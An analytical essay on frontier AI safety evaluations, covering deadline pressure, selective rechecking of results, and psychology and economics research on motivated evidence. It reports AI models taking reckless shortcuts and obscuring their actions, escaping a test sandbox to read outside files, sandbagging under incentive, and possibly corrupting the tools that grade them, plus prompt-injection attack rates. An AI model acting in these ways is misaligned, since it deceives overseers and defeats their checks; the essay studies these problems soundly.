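# Release pressure and selective evidence in frontier model safety evaluations

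## How a frontier model is tested before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Only a few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Before each launch, these companies run safety evaluations, which test whether the new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives the people it works for, and whether its protections against misuse work. The developers run most of these tests themselves and also decide whether to launch the model.

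A safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the developer has said it will add safeguards, delay or stop. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing the tests run on it and their results.

Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the company treated the model as having "High" capability in biology and cybersecurity under this framework, and that an internal Safety Advisory Group found the new cyber safeguards sufficient. Google DeepMind works under Google's Frontier Safety Framework. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of common practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists Google's framework among the policies that tie named capabilities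 to decisions about safeguards.

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model is a convenient example of testing before release because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers every stage from late training to launch, in more than 200 pages.

### From snapshot to system card

Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, during training. The release candidate is the snapshot they intend to launch. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6. Some had been trained to refuse harmful requests. Others were "helpful-only" versions without that training, which let testers see what the model could do even where the public version would refuse. Some snapshots did best in biology, others in hacking or independent research. For its automated biology tests, Anthropic reported the highest score from any snapshot, which errs on the side of caution.

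Automated tests are the quickest part of testing. A program sets the questions or tasks, and software usually grades the answers. On a set of virology questions with images, Opus 4.6 scored 48%, while human experts averaged 22%. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such tests often give an incomplete picture of what a model can do, and that slower methods that involve people can probe complex scenarios more deeply.

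One slower method is red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm, to expose its weaknesses before release. More than a dozen specialists, including virologists and immunologists, tested Opus 4.6 on the whole process from conceiving a biological weapon to spreading it. They found the model fast and useful for summarising literature and brainstorming, but poor at telling valuable ideas from implausible ones.

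Another test is the uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. In one trial, Anthropic split twenty molecular biologists with PhDs into a group with the model and a group with only the internet, and gave them up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on novel biological workflows. The group with the model scored about twice as high, though the expert graders did not broadly rate any single plan as highly creative or likely to succeed. In a second trial, PhD-level experts wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted the critical failures. Protocols written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures out of a possible 18.

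Because these exercises take longer, Anthropic ran them on an earlier helpful-only snapshot and used automated scores to show that it was about as capable as the released model. Opus 4.6 had already passed the marks on most of the automated tests for the next biological threshold, so those tests could no longer provide reassurance, and the company relied mainly on the trials and the red teaming. Its most important evidence therefore came from a version it did not release. The automated scores could still reveal differences between snapshots (the best score on one test of creative biology was 0.60), so the comparison was informative, but nobody knows how the release candidate would have done in the trials.

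The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, both government bodies, also tested the model before launch. At Anthropic, specialist teams wrote up the findings, a separate team criticised them, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. They released Opus 4.6 under the company's AI Safety Level 3 protections, having judged that it had not reached the next thresholds for biological weapons and for automating AI research. In the system card released with the model, Anthropic conceded that the biological judgement was "less clear" than it would like.

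The sequence has changed a little since. By the time Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 appeared in September 2026, the company was also publishing periodic risk reports on all its models together, and it reserved the right to skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. Comparison with an earlier model can also replace some testing. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 based its risk judgement partly on Opus 5 being no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose alignment risk (the risk from a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) the company had assessed as very low. This method saves a great deal of labour, but it carries over any error in the earlier judgement. By September, Anthropic had raised its estimate of that risk from very low to low, after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity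 tests.

### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

Safety evaluations measure three different things, and a pass means something different in each.

A capability test measures the most a model can do, and the model passes if it scores low. Anthropic calls most of its capability tests "rule-out" evaluations. If the score stays below a set threshold, the company concludes that the model lacks the dangerous ability. A higher score means only that the test can't exclude the ability. "Rule-in" evaluations have a higher threshold, and reaching it counts as positive evidence of danger. One pair of virology tasks has both thresholds. A score below 50% rules out the ability, a score above 80% reaches the rule-in threshold for Safety Level 3, and a score in between calls for more testing. On the influenza task, Opus 4.6 scored 79% on the best of its five attempts, which Anthropic treated as reaching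 the upper threshold.

Capability testing aims to find the limit of what a model can do, so it depends on elicitation, which means using tools, prompts, computing budget or further training to draw out the model's strongest performance.

A behaviour test examines what a model tends to do when it isn't forced, such as whether it lies about finished work or takes risky steps without permission. Anthropic's main behaviour test is an automated audit in which another AI model plays the user, invents tools and documents, and tries to draw out bad conduct. The audit of Opus 4.6 used roughly 770 starting instructions, each run three times, and an AI model graded every transcript. The audit has no fixed pass mark. Anthropic compared the scores with those of earlier models and found Opus 4.6 about level with its predecessor, Opus 4.5. It also warned that the audit was tiny compared with real use and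 was certain to miss some very rare failures.

A safeguard test measures how well a model's protections hold up against attack. A low rate of successful attacks is reassuring, provided the model doesn't achieve it by also refusing harmless requests. One common attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while working for someone else. When Opus 4.6 was operating a computer with its safeguards on and time to reason, 9.7% of single attempts succeeded. With 200 attempts against the same model and safeguards, the attacker achieved 57.1% of its goals. In coding tasks, no attack succeeded, even with 200 attempts.

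Weak testing generally makes a model look safer than it is. Developers want high scores on ordinary benchmarks, which gives them every reason to fix a badly run test. On a test for dangerous capabilities, however, they want a low score, and a broken tool, a clumsy prompt, a short time limit or a refusal will each lower it. OpenAI accordingly describes its evaluations as only a lower bound on what a model could do. Similarly, a less thorough audit finds less misconduct, and an attacker who gives up early finds fewer vulnerabilities. Some errors raise the score instead, as when a model has seen the answers during training. A low score alone therefore does not show whether the model lacked the capability or the test failed to detect it.

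### Where someone has to choose

Each step leaves room for judgement. A reader can ask whether a given choice could have biased the evidence, whether there is reason to think it did, and whether the outcome would have been different without it. The Opus 4.6 card has examples of each.

Developers decide what to test, and they leave some risks and tasks out. Anthropic prioritized biology and ran no evaluations of its own for chemical weapons. It left nuclear risks to a US government agency whose results it does not publish. Anthropic also ran only 37 of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench, a public benchmark, citing infrastructure and timing. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges in a similar benchmark, CVE-Bench, and also cited infrastructure. The missing challenges almost certainly made no difference in these cases, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the challenges it was given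 and OpenAI applied its High cyber safeguards anyway. In other cases, dropping tasks could make a model look safer than it is.

How hard to push is a bigger matter. In one task the model must speed up a piece of low-level machine-learning code. Opus 4.6 managed a 190-fold speedup inside Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, and a 427-fold speedup inside an experimental one. By the company's own estimate a 200-fold gain represents about eight hours of expert effort and a 300-fold gain about forty. So the scaffold alone moved the result from roughly a working day to more than a working week. Anthropic published both numbers, and both were past the 100-fold mark for the test, so the verdict on this task was the same either way. On a test where the model sits near the line, a difference like that would settle it. Opus 4.6 solved an average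 of 21.24 out of 45 hard software problems, for instance, when the mark was 22.5. (Little hung on that one, because the company had already met the requirements attached to it.)

Developers also have to decide how many times to run a test and how long it should last. Anthropic ran each of its automated AI research evaluations 30 times and in most cases reported the best result, which guards against an unlucky low score. Trials with people are harder to repeat, and their length matters. In the virus-protocol trial, groups with more time averaged fewer critical failures: 8.4 in two days with the older Claude Opus 4, 6.6 in three days with Opus 4.6, and 5.6 in four days with Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 may have been less helpful than Opus 4.5, or its users may have run out of time. Anthropic raises the second possibility alongside the detailed results, but its summary of the release decision gives only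 the first.

Developers can also change a test's pass mark, as Anthropic did in this trial. In earlier rounds it had said that an average below 4.5 critical failures would be an important warning sign. For Opus 4.6 it lowered the threshold to 1.8 after further analysis and talks with experts, reasoning that even a few critical errors would stop someone from carrying out the protocol in a real laboratory. The lower threshold makes the warning harder to trigger. It made no difference here because the average of 6.6 was well above both thresholds, but Anthropic does not specify whether it made the change before or after seeing the scores.

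Finally, the developer chooses how to interpret and report a result. In September 2026, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Those objections are fair, but they would have applied equally to a reassuring score.

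### False passes and selective evidence

A hypothetical example shows how such choices can add up to a wrong answer. Suppose a model is over a limit, but chance variation puts its result under the limit in 30% of runs. A team that runs the test once has a 30% chance of a false pass. Now suppose the team accepts a pass immediately but, after a fail, suspects a glitch, reruns the test and uses the second result. If the runs are independent, the chance of a false pass rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 51%.

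The team has engaged in motivated sampling, which means gathering more evidence after an unwelcome result than after a welcome one, knowingly or not. If it publishes only the second run, its readers get selective evidence, meaning evidence that misleads because what people gathered, kept or reported depended on the results. Running a test twice does no harm in itself. If the team had planned two runs from the start and required the model to pass both, the chance of a false pass would have been 9%.

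The problem in the example is that nobody checked the passing results for glitches. This can happen without fraud. A developer commits fraud if it invents a number or reports one it knows to be false. Here every number is real, and the suspicion of a glitch may be sincere and even correct, since evaluation software does break.

In the Opus 4.6 assessment, Anthropic asked sixteen of its technical staff whether the model could, within three months and with better tools, replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought it unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought it possible already. Several of the five who leaned towards yes had given other answers that seemed to contradict this, so the company contacted all five. Each had either used an easier or different standard or became more pessimistic on reflection, and the headline result was 0 out of 16. Anthropic reports no such check on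 the other eleven, some of whom might have misread the question as setting a harder standard.

The follow-up was uneven and changed the count, but it is much less clear that it changed the decision. The company had set no pass mark for the survey. It treated the threshold as a close call in any case, and prepared the report on sabotage risks that crossing it would have required. The contradictions were also a decent reason to ask again. But there is no way to tell how the survey would have come out if everyone had received the same follow-up.

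A model can also cause a false pass by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Detecting this calls for different evidence, because testers who treat all results evenly may still record a score that is too low. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested GPT-5.4 Thinking for OpenAI, found that the model's accuracy on one set of questions dropped by six percentage points when it had an incentive to do badly, and that it did not sandbag without an explicit goal. Anthropic found no sign of sandbagging in Opus 4.6 that would affect its decision, though scores on two weapons-related tests slipped during training for reasons it could not explain. Selective checking can make sandbagging harder to catch, since a team that double-checks only alarming scores will not recheck a sandbagged one.

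## What is known about deadlines and testing time

Most public evidence about how long developers spend on safety evaluations comes from testers and employees who spoke to journalists anonymously. Anthropic has also published some admissions since February 2026. Neither kind of source gives the full schedule behind a launch, because a tester may know only part of the work and a company chooses which problems to disclose.

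### GPT-4o in 2024

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to speed through tests of GPT-4o, which launched that May, to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. The Post cited three people who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. The launch was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. The company sent out invitations to a launch party before testing began, and testers fitted the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. One of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

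A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed the main claim of the three anonymous sources, who would be thin support on their own. The representative said that the evaluations took one week, which was enough to complete them, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed". OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. Both sides agree that the evaluations took a week, but they disagree about whether the short schedule did any harm.

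OpenAI's preparations count in its favour. The team began dry runs a few weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could start as soon as the model was ready. In April the representative had also agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This plan eases some of the pressure on testers, because the company could keep its launch date even after a bad result. OpenAI also held back some multimedia features for more safety work. It delayed the voice function until the autumn because of continuing safety tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

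However, dry runs don't add time for analysing the results, which the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group would be limited. The fallback plan was also useful only if a week of testing could reveal a problem. Employees expected the model to pass, and none of the people quoted claimed that a longer test would have found something dangerous. The evidence that testing was compressed is about as strong as any in this field, but the effect on the verdict is unknown.

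The short testing time for GPT-4o may not have been an isolated case. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, before those tests, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet a shipping date. Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

### Days for o3 and months for GPT-4

Less than a year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), attributes the account to eight people familiar with the matter. Testers had up to six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a new model built to reason at length before answering. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called this reckless: "This is when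 we should be more cautious, not less."

The evidence does not support so sharp a contrast between testing times for GPT-4 and o3. It compares the longest time any tester had with GPT-4, "up to six months", with the shortest time any tester had with o3, "less than a week". For example, an outside group could have had four days with o3 while OpenAI's own staff had been testing snapshots of it for weeks.

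Windows Central recounts that testers discovered dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 two months into the process, according to a person who knew the work. A test lasting days would have ended before then. Still, the date of a discovery depends on how many people are looking, when they start and what tools they have, and a team with better software might have found the same capabilities in the first week. The anecdote is good evidence that a danger can stay hidden for weeks from people who are searching for it, but it is not evidence that o3 had a hidden danger.

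The newspaper also reported a gap in the tests themselves. OpenAI had committed to specialised misuse testing with custom data sets, outside experts and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a particular task), but had done this only with older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, a smaller model, mentioned that GPT-4o could solve one biological task after fine-tuning but gave no such result for newer models. Fine-tuning is a powerful form of elicitation, so leaving it out could matter more than losing a few days. A deadline is one possible reason for leaving it out, but fine-tuning is also expensive and no rule required it.

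OpenAI replied that automated testing had made it more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former technical employee had criticised OpenAI for testing intermediate snapshots instead of the finished model, and the company answered that the snapshots were nearly identical to what it released. In the replies reported by City AM and The Decoder, OpenAI did not dispute the shorter schedule. The report had eight sources, so it is reasonable to believe that some testers had only days, but how much testing OpenAI did in total is much less clear.

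### Opus 4.6 and its own test software

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, has a passage headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure". In it, Anthropic disclosed that staff working "under time pressure" had used Opus 4.6 extensively, through its coding tool Claude Code, to debug the software that was testing the model, analyse results and fix problems.

Anthropic named the risk that a misaligned model could influence the tools that measure it. For example, a grading program might break the day before a deadline, and an engineer might ask the model to repair it. The repaired program might run but mark some correct answers as wrong, which would lower the model's score on a dangerous task.

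Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, for two reasons. It believed that models trained under its standard practices were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this model. The second reason is partly circular, because the model may have helped repair some of the tests Anthropic relied on. But Anthropic also had reports from staff who used the model daily and from outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, and a scheming model would have had to fool all of them. Anthropic's conclusion still depends heavily on the first reason, which is a judgement about its training methods that the tests are supposed to check.

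Even without scheming, a repair can be wrong, and a broken test can give a false pass. Anthropic gave a similar warning that, as models improve and timelines stay compressed, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It said it was monitoring the problem and developing countermeasures. It did not specify in the passage how many days the team had, which evaluations needed repair, or whether a person had checked each fix.

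Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of time pressure than either newspaper story because it comes from the developer and describes what people did under that pressure. Anthropic also gave timing as a reason for skipping three Cybench challenges. Neither case shows that time pressure changed a safety conclusion.

### A 24-hour check on Mythos Preview

A stronger case came two months later with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic offered only to selected partners, largely because it was so good at hacking. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it had set aside 24 hours for testing before the model's first wide use inside the company, and conceded that this testing had missed the most concerning behaviour.

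With earlier models, which had no such window, employees could start using a snapshot as soon as tests run during training suggested it was ready. This time Anthropic kept the first usable version out of its agentic tools, in which a model acts on a computer by itself, while a team ran about a dozen lightweight assessments in parallel. The team ran the automated audit at a larger scale, checked for sandbagging and replayed a week of real coding requests. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make it up. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic opened the model to internal use on February 24.

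Employees saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. The model took reckless shortcuts to finish tasks and sometimes tried to obscure what it had done. Anthropic conceded that it had not known how much risk these versions posed when it first decided to use them.

Anthropic's own review gave several causes. The AI model that conducts the audits cannot easily simulate very long working sessions, where the problems arose. The worst behaviours were also rare, so finding them would have taken a large number of transcripts. Because only a small group of testers had access, the model being tested was used for fewer kinds of work than it would be in normal use. The 24-hour limit also encouraged the team to concentrate on the most blatant failures. Only the last cause is directly about time, so a week with the same tools might have produced the same result.

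Six weeks passed between the start of internal use and the publication of the system card. During that time Anthropic saw the incidents, changed the model's training in response, and came to believe the final version was greatly improved. Internal use was a more realistic test than the check as well as a longer one, so the effect of the extra time can't be isolated. But if Anthropic had launched the model the day after the check, it would have done so before learning from the incidents. Anthropic plans to repeat the check on future models, with more realistic tests and a rehearsal on an earlier snapshot.

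It also reported finding oversights late in the evaluation of Mythos Preview that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. With an earlier deadline, it might not have found them.

Some of the gaps were still open in September, when Anthropic acknowledged in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that its automated audit had relatively thin coverage of very long tasks and of situations involving several AI agents. Outside evaluators, not these internal tests, had caught the recent incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity testing. A gap that lasts from April to September is more likely due to a shortage of suitable tests than to one rushed day.

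### Testers and employees in 2026

In July 2026, some testers said they were getting far less time to study models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Axios did not say how many testers reported this or name the models. This is weaker evidence than the Financial Times report, although it is more recent and fits the same pattern.

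One response is to start testing earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued that public launch is no longer the important barrier, because a clever misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. In September OpenAI announced that it would let outside groups assess models during training as well as just before launch. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company named no partner and set no terms of access. Earlier access could give testers weeks more without moving a launch date. But more of the testing would be on unfinished snapshots, so someone would still have to check that the results apply to the final model.

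*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in November, is the broadest report of staff concern. It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge of the matter told Axios they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

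OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". As an example, the spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

Mills drew on two dozen sources for the whole article and does not specify how many of them raised the fear about profit. That fear concerns a future decision, so it can't establish that anyone has shortened a test, but it does suggest that people close to these decisions expect strong commercial pressure. Companies do sometimes hold a model back when the danger is plain. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release, and in August OpenAI delayed a model called Astra over concerns about hacking (The Philadelphia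 Inquirer, 2026). Time pressure probably does more damage when the evidence is ambiguous and someone has to ask for another week to understand it.

### Can automation make up for lost days?

OpenAI's main answer in 2025 was that automation lets it do more testing in less time. For some tests this is plainly right. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of every 1,000, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

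1 − 0.999ⁿ

If a model shows a behavior in 1 of every 1,000 runs on average, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10% with 100 runs, 63% with 1,000 and 95% with 3,000. A person testing by hand might need months to get through 3,000 runs. A company with enough computers can do them in a day, so for this kind of test a day of automated testing is more useful than a month of manual testing.

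The Fable 5.1 card describes an incident in an evaluation that one of Anthropic's partners ran in a sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. In one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 exploited a flaw in the sandbox and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. It would very probably not have occurred in a few dozen trials.

The partner then searched its older records and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had already done the same thing in the same evaluation. Automation had produced the transcript, but for some time no one noticed the behaviour in it.

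Reading transcripts is generally a bottleneck. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands of targeted test transcripts, and its experts inspected hundreds or thousands by hand. AI models can read the rest, and already do much of this work, but the quality of the evaluation then depends on another model's judgement. A fast system can also repeat one mistake many times. Gray Swan, a security firm that attacks Claude models for Anthropic, found that some of its runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had let the models think before acting, because a default setting had changed.

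More runs don't help if the test can't produce the behaviour. The calculation above applies only if the rate inside the test is one in 1,000. If the model misbehaves only in day-long sessions on a real company network, and the test consists of short simulated conversations, the rate in the test may be zero, in which case even a million runs will find nothing. This was part of the trouble with Mythos Preview.

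Automation also helps least with the evidence that now matters most. Anthropic based its conclusion about Opus 4.6's biological risks mainly on red teaming and trials with people, so running the automated tests ten times faster would have added very little. The trial participants needed three days, and graders then had to read what they had written.

New tests also take time and money, and faster computers don't remove all of the expense. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

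The argument that automation makes up for shorter testing time is therefore sound for repeated runs of a good test but weak for almost everything else. More computing power can sometimes compensate for a weaker tester. Anthropic found that older models discovered more of the ways to cheat in its training environments when given much more computing power and suitable tools and prompts. However, the accounts of OpenAI's 2025 reply include no figures from the company for how many more runs it was doing or how many people were checking them, so an outsider can't tell whether o3's testers did six months of work in a few days.

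### What a number of days leaves out

Calendar time is the easiest measure of testing to report, but it is a poor measure of effort. One person who tests a model one day a week for six months puts in about 208 hours. Four people working full time for a week put in 160. The first schedule lasts about 26 times as long but involves only 30% more labour. Ten people working full time would put in 400 hours in a week, nearly twice the lone tester's total.

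Developers' figures for testing effort are too vague to support many conclusions. Anthropic said the alignment assessment of Mythos Preview took "many hundreds of hours" of expert time and the one for Mythos 5.1 took "many person-days", so the second could have taken more or less time than the first. Figures for computing budgets are also missing. Axios reported that outside testers often share a single connection with a cap on use, so a group can have access to a model for a week and spend much of that time waiting.

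Extra staff still can't fully make up for a short schedule. People have to read a strange result, think of an explanation and design another test for it, in that order, so ten people can't do this ten times as fast as one. If the first round of testing finishes on the last day of the schedule, there is no second round, however many people and computers were used. The warning to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group in 2024 is a mild example, because the tests were complete but the group had little time to consider what the results meant.

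*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, posted in November 2026 by a researcher using the name annawang, proposed a law barring companies from using a new snapshot internally, except to test it, until a fixed number of days after registering it with an auditor. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because problems involving long tasks, memory or groups of agents are harder to bring out in a short period.

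The post also considers having the developer wait until it has met some condition, rather than for a fixed number of days. A condition could require the things that matter, such as a certain number of long sessions or a human review of every serious anomaly, but someone would have to judge whether the developer had met it. A ten-day wait is easy for anyone to check, but the developer could run all its tests on the first day and leave the model idle for the other nine.

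## Why people test unwelcome results harder

When time is short, testers can't check every result twice, so they have to choose which ones to recheck. People tend to choose the results they dislike, and they can do so in good faith. Psychologists call the wider habit motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning that leans towards a conclusion the person wants.

In *The case for motivated reasoning*, an influential account, the psychologist Kunda (1990) argues that people can approach a question with an accuracy goal or a directional goal. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, so they work harder, attend more carefully to the relevant information and use the methods that seem most appropriate. People with a directional goal want a particular answer and use the methods that seem most likely to produce it. They still can't believe whatever they like, because they also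 need a justification that seems reasonable.

AI testers can find plenty of reasonable grounds for doubting an unwelcome result. A tester can't dismiss a high score on a hacking test just because it would delay a launch, but can reasonably ask whether the model had seen the answers during training.

### The saliva test

Peter Ditto and David Lopez published the best-known experiment on this habit in 1992. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of it. Ditto and Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see if it turned green. Ditto and Lopez had told some people that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not.

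The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. This was good news for people who thought green meant illness and bad news for people who thought it meant health. Those with bad news waited longer before accepting that the test was finished, and more of them tested themselves again. They also named more irregularities in their recent lives that might have spoiled the result, which is the kind of justification Kunda's account requires.

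One objection is that retesting bad news can be rational. Suppose 5% of people have a deficiency and a test gives the right answer 90% of the time. Someone with a bad result has only a 32% chance of having the deficiency, while someone with a good result has a 99% chance of being healthy. A sensible person would repeat the test after a bad result but not after a good one. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, raised this problem with earlier observations of patients who seek second opinions. Serious diagnoses are usually rare as well as unwelcome, so it is hard to know whether people doubt them because they are rare or because they are unwelcome.

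An AI developer can use the same defence. If its previous models were all far below a threshold, a high score from the next one is surprising and deserves another look. But the defence gets weaker as models approach the threshold. If the team thinks there is a 50% chance that the new model is over the threshold, and the test is right 90% of the time, a high score is as likely to be wrong as a low one. If the team expects the model to be over the threshold, it has more reason to recheck a low score than a high one. Opus 4.6 had already passed the marks on most of its automated biology tests, so by then a low result in that area deserved at least as much suspicion as a high one.

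### Where the bias enters

Gesiarz and colleagues designed a game in which the welcome and unwelcome answers were equally likely. Players watched televisions and telephones pass along a conveyor belt and had to judge whether they were in a television factory, where 60% of the items were televisions, or a telephone factory, where 60% were telephones. They could watch as long as they liked before answering.

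The researchers also told players that they had each "invested" in one kind of factory. Players gained points for visiting that kind and lost points for visiting the other, whatever they guessed. Separately, they gained points for correct answers and lost points for wrong ones, so wishful thinking could only lose them money.

The 84 players still favored the welcome answer. They mistook 31% of the unwelcome factories for welcome ones, but only 25% of the welcome factories for unwelcome ones. They also watched fewer items before reaching the welcome answer and accepted weaker evidence for it. A second study, with 92 people, produced the same pattern. The effect was modest, but the stakes were also small (100 points were worth one cent), and the game doesn't show whether the effect would grow or shrink when a product launch depends on the answer.

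The researchers fitted a model to find out where the bias entered. In the model, each player keeps a running tally between two lines, one for each answer. Every item moves the tally, with some random noise, and the player answers when it reaches a line. In the version that fitted best, the tally started slightly closer to the welcome answer, at 0.512 on a scale where 0.5 is neutral. It also moved faster when the player was in the welcome factory, which the researchers interpret as people giving more weight to welcome evidence. By the model's estimates, 62% of players started closer to the welcome answer, and 87% had a tally that moved faster in the welcome factory.

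Players stopped earlier when they reached the welcome answer, but the model explains this without a separate stopping rule. Starting closer to the threshold for an answer is mathematically the same as moving the threshold closer, so the experiment can't distinguish a hopeful expectation from a lower standard of proof.

It is useful in practice to know whether people start out favoring the welcome conclusion or give welcome evidence more weight. Longer testing would mostly correct an initial preference, because it matters less as evidence accumulates. If people weigh the evidence unevenly, longer testing may not help and could even make them more confident in the wrong answer.

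*Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, a set of four experiments from April 2026, complicates the idea that motivation changes how much weight people give evidence. The researchers separated what people could see from where they looked and how they responded. Motivation changed the last two, and where people looked explained the differences in what they saw. If the same is true of testers, it is mildly encouraging, because a company can decide in advance which transcripts its staff must read, even though it can't easily change what they hope for.

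Not all the research in this area has held up. Kunda drew partly on studies of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they act against their beliefs. The theory predicts that people who freely choose to write an essay against their own views will change those views more than people who had little choice. *When replication fails* (Sleegers, 2024) discusses an attempt by 39 laboratories to confirm this with 4,898 participants. The study, the largest on dissonance to that point, did not find the predicted effect. Rechecking bad news is a different behaviour, so this failure doesn't refute the saliva test findings, but it is a reason to be cautious about the older literature as a whole.

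### When a company has to persuade a regulator

Players in the factory game only had to make up their own minds, but a company that wants approval for a product has to persuade someone else. Economists have modeled what a perfectly rational company would do in that position, and they find that biased evidence can arise without wishful thinking.

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, modelled a company seeking a regulator's approval for a product. The company benefits equally from approval whether the product is good or bad, while the regulator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. The company pays for the research and decides when to stop, but every result is public. In the simplest version, the company can ask for approval only once, and the regulator can't demand more research.

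Suppose the regulator starts out 60% sure that a product is good and will approve it at 80%. If research is nearly free, the company keeps going until the regulator is either 80% sure that the product is good or almost certain that it is bad. The company stops at 80% because more research could only hurt its case. It wins approval for every good product and 37.5% of the bad ones. It gains this advantage entirely by choosing when to stop, without hiding or falsifying anything, and four out of five approved products are good, as the regulator required.

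A regulator can remove this advantage by committing to a standard before the research starts. Henry and Ottaviani found that this eliminates both kinds of error when research is free and waiting does no harm. But when research is expensive or delay is harmful, a demanding standard makes companies give up too early on products that might have turned out well. Society can then be better off if the company keeps control.

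Their results would be the same if the company did its research privately, provided it could prove what it found and the regulator could see how long the research lasted. Outsiders usually don't know how long AI testing lasted.

*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) models a company that can test a product for free until a deadline, when a regulator decides whether to keep it on the market. Both want to withdraw a product that is certainly unsafe, but the regulator is more cautious when there is doubt. Testing sometimes gives conclusive proof of safety or danger. Such proof tends to come sooner for safe products than for unsafe ones, so both sides grow more worried as time passes without it. The company can test openly, or it can test privately and then disclose everything or nothing.

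For example, suppose a product has an 80% chance of being safe, and the regulator will keep it only if that chance is at least 75%. A full period of testing proves that 77% of safe products are safe and that 39% of unsafe products are dangerous. If testing proves neither, the chance that the product is safe falls to 60%. The table applies Herresthal's model to two companies, one that would keep a product with a 55% chance of being safe and one that would keep a product with a 30% chance. Its results for private testing are for the equilibrium that is best for the company.

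| Company's own standard | Testing | Unsafe products kept | Safe products withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Open | 0% | 23% |
| 55% | Private | 61% | 0% |
| 30% | Open | 86% | 0% |
| 30% | Private | 61% | 0% |

The company with the 55% standard tests for the full period whether or not testing is private. As one would expect, private testing lets it stay silent about a worrying lack of proof, so the regulator leaves many unsafe products on the market that it would otherwise have withdrawn.

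For the company with the 30% standard, open testing is worse than private testing. The company stops early, when the chance that the product is safe has fallen to 75%, because more testing might lead the regulator to withdraw a product the company still wants to sell. In private, it can keep testing without that risk, and it withdraws the product itself if it finds proof of danger. Both the company and the regulator gain from the extra testing.

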